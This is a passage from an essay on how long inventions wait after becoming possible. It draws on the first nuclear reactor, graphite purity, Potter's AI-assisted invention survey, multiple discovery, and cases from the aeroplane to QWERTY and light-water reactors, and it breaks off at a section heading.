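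Heating alone would not have purified the graphite enough, because boron stays in it at those temperatures. The Americans had to start with coke that contained very little boron, which they found at the Kendall Oil Company in Pennsylvania. Kendall's petroleum coke was among the purest available to the industry, but Pennsylvania's oil industry did not begin until 1859. Park and colleagues reckon that making AGOT graphite was about two parts finding low-boron coke and one part burning off other impurities.

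Using heavy water would have avoided the graphite problem, but producing it would still have required electricity. Only about one hydrogen atom in 6,500 is heavy, and producers in the 1930s concentrated these atoms by passing enormous amounts of current through water. Even the American project had no suitable moderator other than graphite in sufficient quantity and purity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Cubical Lattice Concept*.

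The builders would also have needed a way to measure the reaction without relying on heat. At half a watt, a pile of this size would take about 16 years to warm by one degree, even if no heat escaped. Waiting until it felt warm would have been deadly. With the control strips out, the output of Fermi's pile doubled about every minute, and at that rate half a watt becomes a megawatt in 21 minutes. Fermi stopped at 200 watts because the pile had no proper shielding and people were walking past outside.

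A gold-leaf electroscope might have substituted for modern detectors. Its two charged strips of gold stand apart, and they fall together faster when radiation makes the air conduct electricity. Neutrons make silver briefly radioactive, so the description could have told its readers to leave silver foil in the pile and then hold it near the electroscope. Measuring a pile with *k* below 1 also takes a source of neutrons. Fermi's team used radium mixed with beryllium, and the uranium ore would have contained enough radium for that. All this would have required years of practice. Without it, a workshop that had raised *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 would have seen no sign of progress, like Arthur and Polak's circuit program after they removed an intermediate goal.

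### The German judgement on graphite

In 1941 Germany had electric furnaces, neutron sources and Nobel-class physicists, but still rejected graphite. The usual explanation is that the physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake. Reed says this experimental error made the German programme turn to scarce heavy water. Park and colleagues, who translated the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer, dispute this explanation.

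In January 1941 Bothe measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of graphite from the Siemens company, the purest carbon that Germany made in quantity. He calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns per atom (a millibarn is a unit of target area, and a larger target captures more neutrons). He then burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon itself. A colleague, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a pile could not work if carbon's absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's result was uncertain by 1 millibarn either way, so carbon looked close to hopeless.

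The modern figure for pure carbon is about 3.15. Bothe and Fermi both used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made Bothe's total about 20% too high. Much of the remaining excess came from boron, which had escaped as a gas when the graphite burned, by a process that chemists did not fully understand until the 1950s. Fermi burned American graphite in the same month and was equally puzzled to find less than half the expected absorption in the ash.

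The lack of knowledge and the lack of pure material reinforced each other. Physicists could not measure carbon's neutron absorption properly without a pure sample, and nobody would pay for tonnes of pure carbon without evidence that it was suitable. In April 1940, Fermi and a colleague in America measured 3.0 millibarns using ordinary commercial graphite. The encouraging result was almost certainly due to a flaw in the experiment, but by luck it was close to the true value for carbon.

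Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron in the Siemens graphite a few months after Bothe's test. In February 1942 the German army's review acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was "practically impossible". Park and colleagues consider this a rational decision, since the available coke was poor and the steel industry desperately needed it. Their corrected figure for the Siemens graphite is 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for AGOT. AGOT raised *k* by 0.7% over Speer graphite. Rough scaling from that difference suggests that the Siemens graphite would have lowered *k* below 1 even in a pile of pure oxide.

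Materials may not be the whole explanation. Siemens had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, and one of its managers claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. If the Germans had known the true figure for carbon, they might have looked harder for a better source. They would still have had to find one, as would anyone in 1800 who had a perfect description of a reactor.

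### From half a watt to a power station

Even a working copy of Fermi's pile would have had no practical use in 1800. A power station has to produce millions of times more heat, and something has to carry that heat away. The coolant, its pipes and the casings around the uranium all absorb neutrons, so the other materials must be good enough to keep *k* above 1 despite these losses. The large American reactors at Hanford used uranium cased in aluminium, which nobody isolated until 1825 and which became cheap only after Hall and Héroult's process of 1886.

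A reactor would not strictly have needed a turbine or generator. James Watt's steam engines were already pumping water out of mines in 1800, and a hot enough reactor could have boiled water for one. Making high-pressure pipes that did not leak radioactive water would have been harder than supplying the engine.

The Hanford reactors each produced 250 megawatts of heat within a few years of Fermi's test, but the first usable nuclear electricity did not come until 20 December 1951, when a reactor lit four light bulbs, according to the University of Chicago. The wartime project aimed to make plutonium, not electricity, so the nine-year gap between Fermi's test and that demonstration partly reflects priorities and is a poor measure of how long the engineering had to take.

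### How much time a complete description could save

Nobody spent the years from 1800 to 1942 trying to build a reactor, so 142 years greatly overstates how long a determined effort would take. Some of the prerequisites were missing only because nobody had thought of them. Michael Faraday's generator of 1831 was a copper disk turning between the poles of a magnet, and a good workshop could have made one in 1800. With instructions for better generators, and Watt's engines to drive them, people might have built electric furnaces decades earlier.

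The description could also include solutions that Fermi did not have. Chemists later learned to remove boron from hot graphite with chlorine gas, a method that dates from 1947, although chlorine had been known since 1774. Another possibility is charcoal made from sugar, which might have served as a crude moderator without an electric furnace. By 1942 Hanle had found a sugar with practically no boron, and Britain was importing sugar by the shipload in 1800. The charcoal would have to be baked very thoroughly, since one leftover hydrogen atom per hundred carbon atoms doubles the neutron absorption. If it were half as dense as graphite, the pile would also need about four times as much material. This is speculative, but anyone who calls the reactor impossible before electricity would have to rule out such substitutes.

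The opposite claim, that an invention could have come much earlier, has an equally high standard to meet. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that anyone making it must examine every part, material and manufacturing process, because even a minor detail can be crucial. For the reactor, that means insulated wire, furnace linings, vacuum-tight joints, chemical works and trained workers. Many of the steps have to happen in order, because electric furnaces need generators, and the graphite the furnaces produce must then be tested for months.

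The Soviet Union did receive something close to a complete description. According to Reed, its first reactor followed a Hanford pile design that Soviet spies had obtained. It started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, identifies uranium as a significant constraint on the Soviet programme and reports that stocks seized in Germany brought its first plutonium-producing reactor forward by about a year. The German invasion had also made the work a lower priority, so a shortage of materials does not explain the whole delay. Still, an industrial state with excellent physicists, a working design and a strong motive had to wait for uranium.

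A determined programme begun in 1800 might have built a reactor in roughly 30 to 60 years, between the 1830s and the 1860s. This estimate is a guess, and it depends heavily on whether early products such as electric light could pay for the later stages. It also assumes that the builders had what amounts to a manual of nineteenth-century engineering, because instructions that saved a century would have to explain how to build generators, furnaces and chemical plants as well as a reactor. The reactor design alone would save much less time.

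### Four years from fission to a reactor

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. Otto Hahn discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the discovery became public in January 1939. Ord recounts that three physicists or groups besides Szilard then independently saw that a chain reaction might be possible, all within about a week of one another. By March, a team in Paris was experimenting with uranium in a copper sphere. Fermi's pile ran less than four years after Hahn's discovery.

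Getting the materials took longer. The US Navy's first grant for Fermi's research, in 1939, was $1,500, and a poorly run committee held the American project back until late 1941. Fermi's group set up its first lattice of uranium and graphite around July 1941, using about 7 tons of uranium oxide. By the start of 1942, Smyth writes, most of the physicists involved believed that a working pile was probably possible if they could get pure enough graphite and uranium metal. They had to wait almost nine more months for enough of either.

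But they were waiting for existing industries to change their methods, not for new industries to appear. When the project demanded the highest wartime priority, the government took over National Carbon's capacity within a week. The company raised its furnace temperature from 2,400 °C to about 3,000 °C and doubled the heating time. The Mallinckrodt chemical works in St. Louis turned Hoffman's ether method into a process that delivered 30 tons of uranium oxide a month. Westinghouse had been making uranium metal at about $1,000 a pound, but by November 1942 the price had fallen to $22. Crews then stacked the pile in about two weeks.

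In the model's terms, the idea arrived in 1939 and the last materials became available in the autumn of 1942, so the waiting time was close to zero. This treats the discovery of fission as a prerequisite. If the discovery is instead part of the idea, a reactor may have been possible well before anyone thought of it. Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

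Given a complete description of a reactor, engineers might have been able to build one well before 1934. Factories had been making graphite in electric furnaces since the 1890s, and by the early 1920s American firms had extracted more than 100 grams of radium for medicine and luminous paint. Each gram comes from ore containing about 3 tonnes of uranium, so at least 300 tonnes of uranium had passed through their works, about eight times as much as Fermi's pile contained. Engineers in 1920 would still have had to find low-boron coke and purify the uranium, but they already had working furnaces, refineries and mines.

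## How long inventions have waited after becoming possible

The first reactor was built almost as soon as it became possible, but it was a wartime project with top priority and may be a poor guide to how long other inventions waited. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, how much earlier people could have made each of 190 inventions.

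### Potter's survey

The model estimated the earliest date at which a skilled team could plausibly have produced an invention within five years, using only the tools of the period and making no new scientific discoveries. It also estimated the earliest date at which the work would have been straightforward for such a team. It produced dates for 166 of the 190 inventions.

For 64% of these inventions, the earliest plausible date fell within 50 years of the actual one. The gap was between 50 and 100 years for about 18%, and more than 100 years for another 18%, or roughly 30 inventions. Of the straightforward dates, 90% were within 50 years of the actual one. Technology held inventions back more often than science did, so inventors usually knew enough before they had good enough parts, materials or tools.

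The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the result reassuring and concludes in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they become possible. But "quite quickly" is a generous description of a wait of up to 50 years. Parts that improve by only 5% a year become more than 11 times better over 50 years, which leaves room for a considerable overhang. If the plausible dates are right, more than a third of the inventions waited even longer.

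Tabarrok lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom (which wove patterns from punched cards) as quite late, and asks whether they have something in common. Some are very simple. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper, and early canners sealed food in glass bottles and boiled them. This is expected under the latest-arrival model, because the idea is more likely to come last when a device has few prerequisites. The loom fits less well because it needed hooks, needles and chains of cards.

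### How far to trust the dates

Potter's estimates come from a model with information about how each invention works. This hindsight can make an invention look easier than it was, particularly if the histories leave out a dull but essential part. Jason Crawford gives an example in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* He used to wonder why navies had no flag-signalling systems until the late 1700s, since flags are so simple. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to read flags at a distance, which makes the wait much shorter. Potter published the full prompt and answer for each invention, so specialists can check for similar omissions.

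Other features of the survey make the waits look shorter. The team may not do new science, so it can't discover fission early, for example. The five-year limit also rules out long programmes, so a reactor project that needed 40 years to build its own industries would count as impossible in 1800.

A more serious problem is that the list contains only inventions that somebody has already made. Suppose half of all inventions wait 10 years after becoming possible and the other half wait 100, and this never changes. The true average is 55 years. All the inventions that became possible in 1876 now exist, so a historian would get their average right. But of those that became possible in 1976, the quick half appeared in 1986 and the slow half will not appear until 2076. The historian can list only the quick half, and would conclude that the average wait had fallen from 55 years to 10.

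Grouping inventions by the year somebody made them, instead of the year they became possible, does not fully solve this problem. If the number of inventions becoming possible doubles every 25 years, the inventions made each year include about 12 quick ones for every slow one, because far fewer inventions were becoming possible when the slow ones did. The average wait then appears to be about 17 years. Nobody can correct the error by adding the missing cases, because they are devices that people could build today but have not thought of.

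Waits may also have actually become shorter. Crawford measures the wait from when an invention is both technically possible and able to find buyers. Its length depends on how many people are doing research, how easily they communicate, how large the market is and whether society disapproves. On this view, a wait of many years is normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the 18th or 19th century, and centuries for anything older. Crawford can't immediately think of a gap that his model leaves unexplained. A reader objected that social restrictions can explain any delay, which makes the model hard to prove wrong.

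### When two people invent the same thing

Near-simultaneous inventions suggest that the inventors shared a binding constraint, and this evidence does not rely on a language model's judgement. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If two people were each equally likely to invent the telephone at any moment in a century, they would have about a 2% chance of doing so within a year of each other. A near-tie is much more likely if both were waiting for the same missing input and it reached them at about the same time.

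In an earlier article, which (Roughly) Daily excerpted in 2025, Potter observes that once people began to understand electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive machines or produce light. Large problems also attract many inventors, who use the same materials and tools and reach similar solutions.

The gap between the first and second inventors can also hint at how long an invention had been possible. Suppose that once its prerequisites exist, people independently come up with it at a steady rate of *λ* per year. The first inventor then appears after 1/*λ* years on average, and the second another 1/*λ* years later. If second inventors typically follow two years after first ones, the first ones probably waited about two years too. But this works only if the rate is steady. If the rate stays near zero for three centuries and then shoots up, the second inventor will still follow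 soon after the first, even though the invention had been possible for centuries.

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, reports that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases intensively. We can't tell from these counts how common such cases are, because nobody counted the inventions that had only one inventor. If each pair of inventors with nothing in common had a 2% chance of a near-tie, 7,500 pairs would produce about 150 near-ties by luck.

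The 1922 list is also mostly about science and mathematics. Only 13 of its 148 entries are in the group for practical mechanical inventions, although the telephone and telegraph appear elsewhere on the list. Some entries are far from simultaneous, such as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which are dated 1865 and 1900.

Estimates of how often people independently reinvent things vary widely. Potter cites estimates by the economist Matt Clancy that 2 to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented in the next decade. If that chance stayed constant, the average wait for a reinvention would be about 120 years. A study of patent disputes between 1998 and 2014 implies a rate about 40 times lower. Both rates probably understate how replaceable inventors are, since few people try to invent something they can already buy. Potter's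 own historical review found that multiple invention was extremely common.

Merton thought that even discoveries made by only one person supported his theory. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 argument that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the single ones are what need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the idea as single discoveries being "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that someone else would have made them if the first announcement hadn't stopped them trying. This is plausible, but it allows almost any discovery to count as support for the theory.

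Unpublished discoveries provide a fairer test, because they can't discourage other people from pursuing the same discovery. Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century English scientist, left many results unpublished that others later rediscovered. He established the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. By 1781 Cavendish had also reached what is now called Ohm's law, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it. Two examples from one unusual man don't establish an average wait, but they show that an inevitable discovery can still come decades after it becomes possible.

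Merton was more cautious about inevitability than his slogan suggests. He pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He thought a scientific genius was equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists, who together would have made the same discoveries. If he was right, adding researchers can shorten the wait for an idea, though by an unknown amount.

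It is also hard to establish that two inventors worked independently. Merton describes how the statistician W. Allen Wallis numbered the tables in a textbook by the page they appeared on, then learned that a 1932 handbook used the same system. Wallis was almost certain he had a copy of the handbook in his office, and could not rule out having seen the system there and forgotten it.

Lawyers have argued about how often people invent the same thing independently, because patents are supposed to reward people for things others would not have invented. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley claims that separate teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. He thinks the true exceptions often began with an accident or a failed experiment. In *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), John Howells and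 Ron Katznelson dispute his facts about Edison, Watt, the Wright brothers and others. In a rebuttal on IPWatchdog (2011), they add that Lemley relied on histories that had not established that the cases were simultaneous, or even inventions. They think invention is often a series of "related but different" steps. If they are right, some inventions that appear simultaneous came from people building on one another's work, and a shared constraint isn't needed to explain them.

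### The aeroplane

In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner and engineer, sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. No engine of the time was light and powerful enough to keep it in the air. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, including roughly 80 kg for the engine, and flew on about 12 horsepower, or one horsepower for every 28 kg.

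A heavier engine needs more power to lift it, and therefore has to be heavier again. If an engine weighs *w* kg per horsepower, an aeroplane otherwise like the Flyer would have a total weight of

*M* = 260 / (1 − *w*/28) kg

At 7 kg per horsepower, close to the Wrights' figure, this gives about 350 kg, rising to 520 kg at 14 and about 2,400 kg at 25. At 28 the engine can lift only its own weight, so no aeroplane of this kind can fly, however big its engine. The real limit is lower, because a heavier machine also needs larger wings. James Watt's steam engines weighed hundreds of kilograms per horsepower, and Gottlieb Daimler's petrol engines of the mid-1880s still weighed 60 or more.

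Marginal Revolution dates a suitable engine to about 1880 and the earliest feasible powered flight to the late 1880s, roughly 15 years before the Wrights. Petrol engines were still too heavy then, so the early date depends on unusually light steam engines. Such engines existed soon afterwards. Clément Ader's steam-powered *Éole* hopped about 50 metres in France in 1890, and Hiram Maxim's steam machine briefly lifted off its test track in England in 1894, but neither inventor could control his machine in the air.

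A good engine was not enough for powered flight. In 1903, Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed little more than the Wrights' 12-horsepower one. His aeroplane fell into the Potomac River in October and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The brothers had spent three seasons learning to steer gliders and had tested up to 200 model wings in a wind tunnel. When no manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks. The lack of a good enough engine had ruled out flight for most of the 19th century, but the last part of the wait was for knowledge of wings and control.

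### The jet engine

In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The energy left over produces thrust. If the compressor and turbine waste too much, nothing is left and the engine can't keep itself running. In a simplified engine, it can do so only if

*η*₍c₎ × *η*₍t₎ > *τ* × *T*₁/*T*₃

The two *η*s are the efficiencies of the compressor and turbine, where 1 means no waste. *T*₁ is the temperature of the incoming air and *T*₃ is the temperature of the gas reaching the turbine, both measured from absolute zero. *τ* is the factor by which perfect compression would raise the air's temperature. It is about 1.49 when the pressure increases fourfold, which is roughly the increase Frank Whittle wanted from his engine.

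With air at 15 °C and gas at 527 °C, the compressor and turbine must each be at least 73% efficient for the engine to run. If the turbine blades can withstand gas at 777 °C, 64% is enough, so a better alloy can make up for a less efficient compressor. Just above the threshold, the engine runs but produces almost no useful power.

Engineers spent decades near that threshold. John Barber had patented a gas turbine in England in 1791. In 1903 the Norwegian Ægidius Elling built one that produced 11 horsepower more than its compressor used. A French machine of 1906 turned only about 3% of its fuel's energy into useful work. Maxime Guillaume patented a jet engine for aircraft in 1921 but never built it. In 1926 the British engineer A. A. Griffith showed that compressors performed badly because the air broke away from their blades, as it does from a wing at too steep an angle. Shaping the blades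 like wings would make them much more efficient.

Whittle applied for his jet engine patent in 1930 and had an engine running in 1937. Lack of money caused part of the delay. The Air Ministry showed no interest, and in 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. Hans von Ohain also had an engine running in 1937. Both men had access to better compressors and metals by then, which suggests that the same technical limits had held them back, though their efforts may not have been entirely separate. Von Ohain seems to have started from his own idea, but Whittle's patent had been public since the early 1930s.

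Even after jet engines worked, the heat their metals could withstand continued to limit them. The Jumo 004, which powered Germany's Me 262 fighter in 1944, often lasted only 10 to 25 hours, partly because Germany was short of nickel and other metals for heat-resistant alloys. British engine builders could use Nimonic 80, a nickel alloy from the early 1940s.

### Babbage's engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed calculating machines far more advanced than any in use, and Tabarrok cites him as a classic example of an inventor ahead of his time. His *difference engines* were meant to print mathematical tables using only addition. For example, the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 1, 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. To find the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. With more columns of number wheels, it can use the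 same method for more complicated formulas.

The British government spent about £17,500 on the first engine, enough to buy more than 20 steam locomotives. Work stopped in 1833 after a dispute between Babbage and his toolmaker, Joseph Clement, with about half of the 25,000 parts finished. People often blamed the failure on metalworking that was not yet accurate enough.

The Science Museum in London tested this explanation by building Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed in the late 1840s. Its engineers measured surviving parts from the first engine and worked to the accuracy Clement had achieved. The calculating section, with about 4,000 parts, worked in 1991. The builders had to correct some mistakes in the drawings, but none that would have stopped Babbage. Accuracy was evidently not the obstacle, though cost may have been. The project is much weaker evidence about cost, because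 the museum used modern machine tools to make large numbers of nearly identical parts.

A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, finished a smaller difference engine in 1853. They sold it to an observatory in Albany, New York, but found hardly any other buyers. So the difference engine was possible in Babbage's lifetime, and weak demand is a better explanation than missing technology for why so few people built one.

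The Analytical Engine is a better example of an idea that came before the technology it needed. Babbage began designing this general-purpose computer, controlled by punched cards, in the 1830s but never completed it. He expected it to take minutes to multiply two large numbers. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, could do more than 300 multiplications a second. Engineers might have built a working computer from gears in the 19th century, but one fast enough to transform calculation required electronics.

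### The bicycle

In 1817 Karl von Drais, a German baron, rode a wooden machine with two wheels in line and no pedals, pushing himself along with his feet. Wheelwrights had been making spoked wheels for thousands of years, and none of the machine's other essential parts seems to have been recent either. People may not have known that a rider can balance on two wheels while moving, since this is not obvious and someone would have had to build the machine to find out. The idea for this first version seems to have come long after people could have built it.

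The bicycle that people wanted to buy had different prerequisites. John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885, which had two wheels of similar size and a chain driving the back one, used steel tubing, wire spokes and ball bearings. Hans Renold had patented a durable roller chain only five years earlier, and John Dunlop's air-filled tyre followed in 1888. Demand also depended on decent roads and an affordable price. Crawford, whose first popular essay asked why the bicycle took so long, now writes on The Roots of Progress that materials, manufacturing methods and market size explain the delay fairly well. This explanation is convincing for the Rover but less so for Drais's machine, which needed none of the new parts.

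### Anaesthesia

Surgery clearly needed pain relief, but ether was first used in a known operation about 300 years after people learned to make it. The German botanist Valerius Cordus described how to make ether from alcohol and sulphuric acid in about 1540. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, might be useful in operations, but surgeons did not take up the idea. The first known operation under ether was in 1842, when Crawford Long, a doctor in the American state of Georgia, removed a growth from a patient's neck.

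This makes the wait as long as 300 years, but that probably overstates the delay, because doctors had little reason to think of inhaling a drug for surgery before chemists began to study gases closely in the late 18th century. The wait from Davy's suggestion was 42 years.

Ogburn and Thomas list ether anaesthesia as a multiple discovery with five names, all between 1842 and 1846, but three of them should not count separately. William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston in October 1846 on the advice of the chemist Charles Jackson, so the two men count as one discovery. James Robinson and Robert Liston used ether in London that December because news had arrived from Boston. That leaves two discoveries, Crawford Long's in 1842 and the Boston group's in 1846.

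Even if the discoveries were nearly simultaneous, that would be little evidence of how long ether anesthesia had been possible. The more recent change was that Americans had begun inhaling ether and laughing gas for fun. Long had noticed that people at ether parties bruised themselves without feeling it. In 1844 Morton's former partner, the dentist Horace Wells, saw a man injure his leg at a laughing-gas show and feel no pain. The next day, Wells had one of his own teeth pulled under the gas.

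## How earlier choices decide which prerequisites exist

Inventors often depend on prerequisites that other people funded for a different purpose. Charlie Taylor could build the Wright brothers' engine in about six weeks partly because carmakers had spent the previous decade improving petrol engines. In the 1890s, steam and electricity were serious rivals to petrol for powering cars. If either had become dominant early, fewer people would have worked on making petrol engines lighter, and the Wrights might have had to wait longer.

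*Path dependence* means that early events and choices shape which technologies are later available or competitive. It usually works through *increasing returns*, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Makers learn to cut costs, suppliers appear, and workers learn the necessary skills. Sometimes the benefit comes from matching everyone else. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which is more useful to a railway if more connecting lines use it. *Lock-in* means that one technology stays dominant because people have built so much around it.

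### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Brian Arthur, the economist behind the circuit simulation, set out the standard model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. If *m* people have already bought A and *n* have bought B, the values to the next buyer are

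value of A = *a* + *r* × *m*

value of B = *b* + *r* × *n*

Here *a* and *b* are the starting values, and *r* is how much each earlier purchase adds. Half of the buyers, called R buyers, start out preferring A, so for them *a* is larger than *b*. The other half, S buyers, start out preferring B. Buyers choose the technology they didn't initially prefer once its lead in sales exceeds the gap between *a* and *b*, divided by *r*.

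Suppose R buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 5, S buyers do the reverse, and each purchase of A or B adds 2 (*r*) to its value. The gap of 5 divided by *r* is 2.5, so once either one leads by three purchases, every buyer will choose it. The table shows one possible run.

| Buyer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
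| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |
| 9 | S | 17 | 14 | A | 5 |

From the eighth buyer on, everyone chooses A. But if three of the four S buyers had come first, B would have led by three and the other six would all have bought B, even though the nine buyers and their tastes were the same.

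Because each arrival is like a coin toss, the lead moves up and down until one technology is ahead by three, which takes nine buyers on average. If each purchase added only 0.2, the winner would need a lead of 26, which would take 676 buyers on average. Lock-in therefore comes faster when early use brings larger improvements. An observer who knows everything except the order of arrival can calculate the odds but can't tell which technology will win. If R buyers switched only when B led by six, A would win two times in three.

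Some technologies instead become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. When two competing technologies both get worse with adoption, buyers turn to the one with fewer users. In Arthur's model, each then ends up with about half the market, regardless of who arrived first.

Increasing returns can also lock in the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are of type R, and each purchase of A raises its value to the next buyer by 2, while each purchase of B raises its value by 3. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 5, and everyone after that does the same. After 100 purchases, A is worth 210 to the next buyer and B is still worth 5, so only a subsidy of more than 205 would persuade that buyer to choose B. If the first 100 buyers had chosen B, it would now be worth 305.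 Each buyer chooses the technology worth more at the time, but everyone after the first few ends up worse off than if all had chosen B.

Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits the model with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. The model itself assumes that nobody owns A or B, so nobody can sell early copies at a loss and recover the money once the technology catches on. It also assumes that buyers can't wait to see which technology will win, and that the improvements never run out. Arthur notes that if they level off, both technologies can survive. The model proves that an inferior technology could win through luck, but finding out how often that happens requires historical evidence.

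### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. On Christopher Sholes's early machines, metal bars swung up to strike the paper, and neighbouring bars jammed when they rose together. Sholes rearranged the letters so that, for most words, the bars came from different directions. Remington began producing typewriters with this QWERTY layout in 1873.

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard layout survived long after the problem it solved had gone. He gave three reasons. Typists' skills had to match their machines. The more typists learned QWERTY, the cheaper it became for an employer to use it. Although a factory could rearrange the keys easily, retraining a typist was expensive. He concluded that competition had led the industry to standardize on the wrong system too early.

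QWERTY can be called "wrong" only if a better keyboard existed. The leading candidate was August Dvorak's layout, invented in 1932. The Library of Congress (2023) describes a wartime test in which the US Navy reported that production rose by about 74% after typists trained on Dvorak's layout. Dvorak was then a Navy commander and the Navy's efficiency expert. The US government ran its own test in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

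Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They object that the Navy compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress differently. It measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first day of training to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four days to the average of the last four, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement. Three later studies found Dvorak typists only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster.

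An advantage that small may not justify retraining. Someone who types for four hours a day would save about 11 minutes each day by typing 5% faster. If retraining took 100 hours, earning that time back would take about two years of work. Critics of David and Arthur therefore use "lock-in" more narrowly. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw restricts harmful lock-in to cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch without great expense. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), also by Liebowitz and Margolis, accepts the weaker claim that the past influences the future, but considers it hardly new.

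QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets choose bad technologies, but its adoption could still affect later inventions. Even if QWERTY is as good as any other layout, typing schools taught it and not its rivals, so anyone who designed a different keyboard also had to supply typists trained to use it.

### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

A factory can make any keyboard layout with the same tools, but different types of nuclear reactor require different industries. Graphite reactors like Chicago Pile-1 need makers of very pure carbon, and heavy-water reactors need plants that produce heavy water. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, need enormous plants that enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235.

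In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. They used graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat. More than four in five of the world's power reactors now use light water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines.

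A submarine needs a compact reactor, and water slows neutrons over a much shorter distance than graphite does. USS *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a reactor that had begun as a design for an aircraft carrier. By then the United States had also built enrichment plants to make bombs. Westinghouse and General Electric had gained experience with light water from naval work, and in the 1960s they sold several power stations at fixed prices, taking large losses to attract customers. This kind of strategy, which Arthur's model leaves out, strengthened light water's lead.

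Countries that at first lacked the same prerequisites chose other designs. Britain and France had little enriched uranium to spare, so they built gas-cooled reactors that ran on natural uranium. Canada built reactors that used heavy water. In 1969 France switched from its gas-cooled design to light-water reactors, which by then had American suppliers and years of operating experience. Canada built its own plants to produce heavy water and kept its design, which shows that a country can stay with a different design if it pays for the industries that design needs.

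It is less clear that the world chose the wrong reactor. Cowan treats light water as inferior, and Britain's later gas-cooled reactors did turn about 41% of their heat into electricity, compared with about 33% for a typical light-water plant. But they were very difficult to build: work on the first, Dungeness B, began in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983. Britain might have solved such problems sooner with more customers and practice, or the design may have been harder to build. Nobody can separate these explanations now, because the rival designs never received equal development.

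Luck doesn't fully explain the Navy's choice of light water either. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in USS *Seawolf*, and began replacing it with a water-cooled one in 1958, after less than two years of service. Light water won a fair test as a submarine engine, and that result gave it a head start in power stations, even though their reactors don't have to be small enough for a submarine.

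### The hardware lottery

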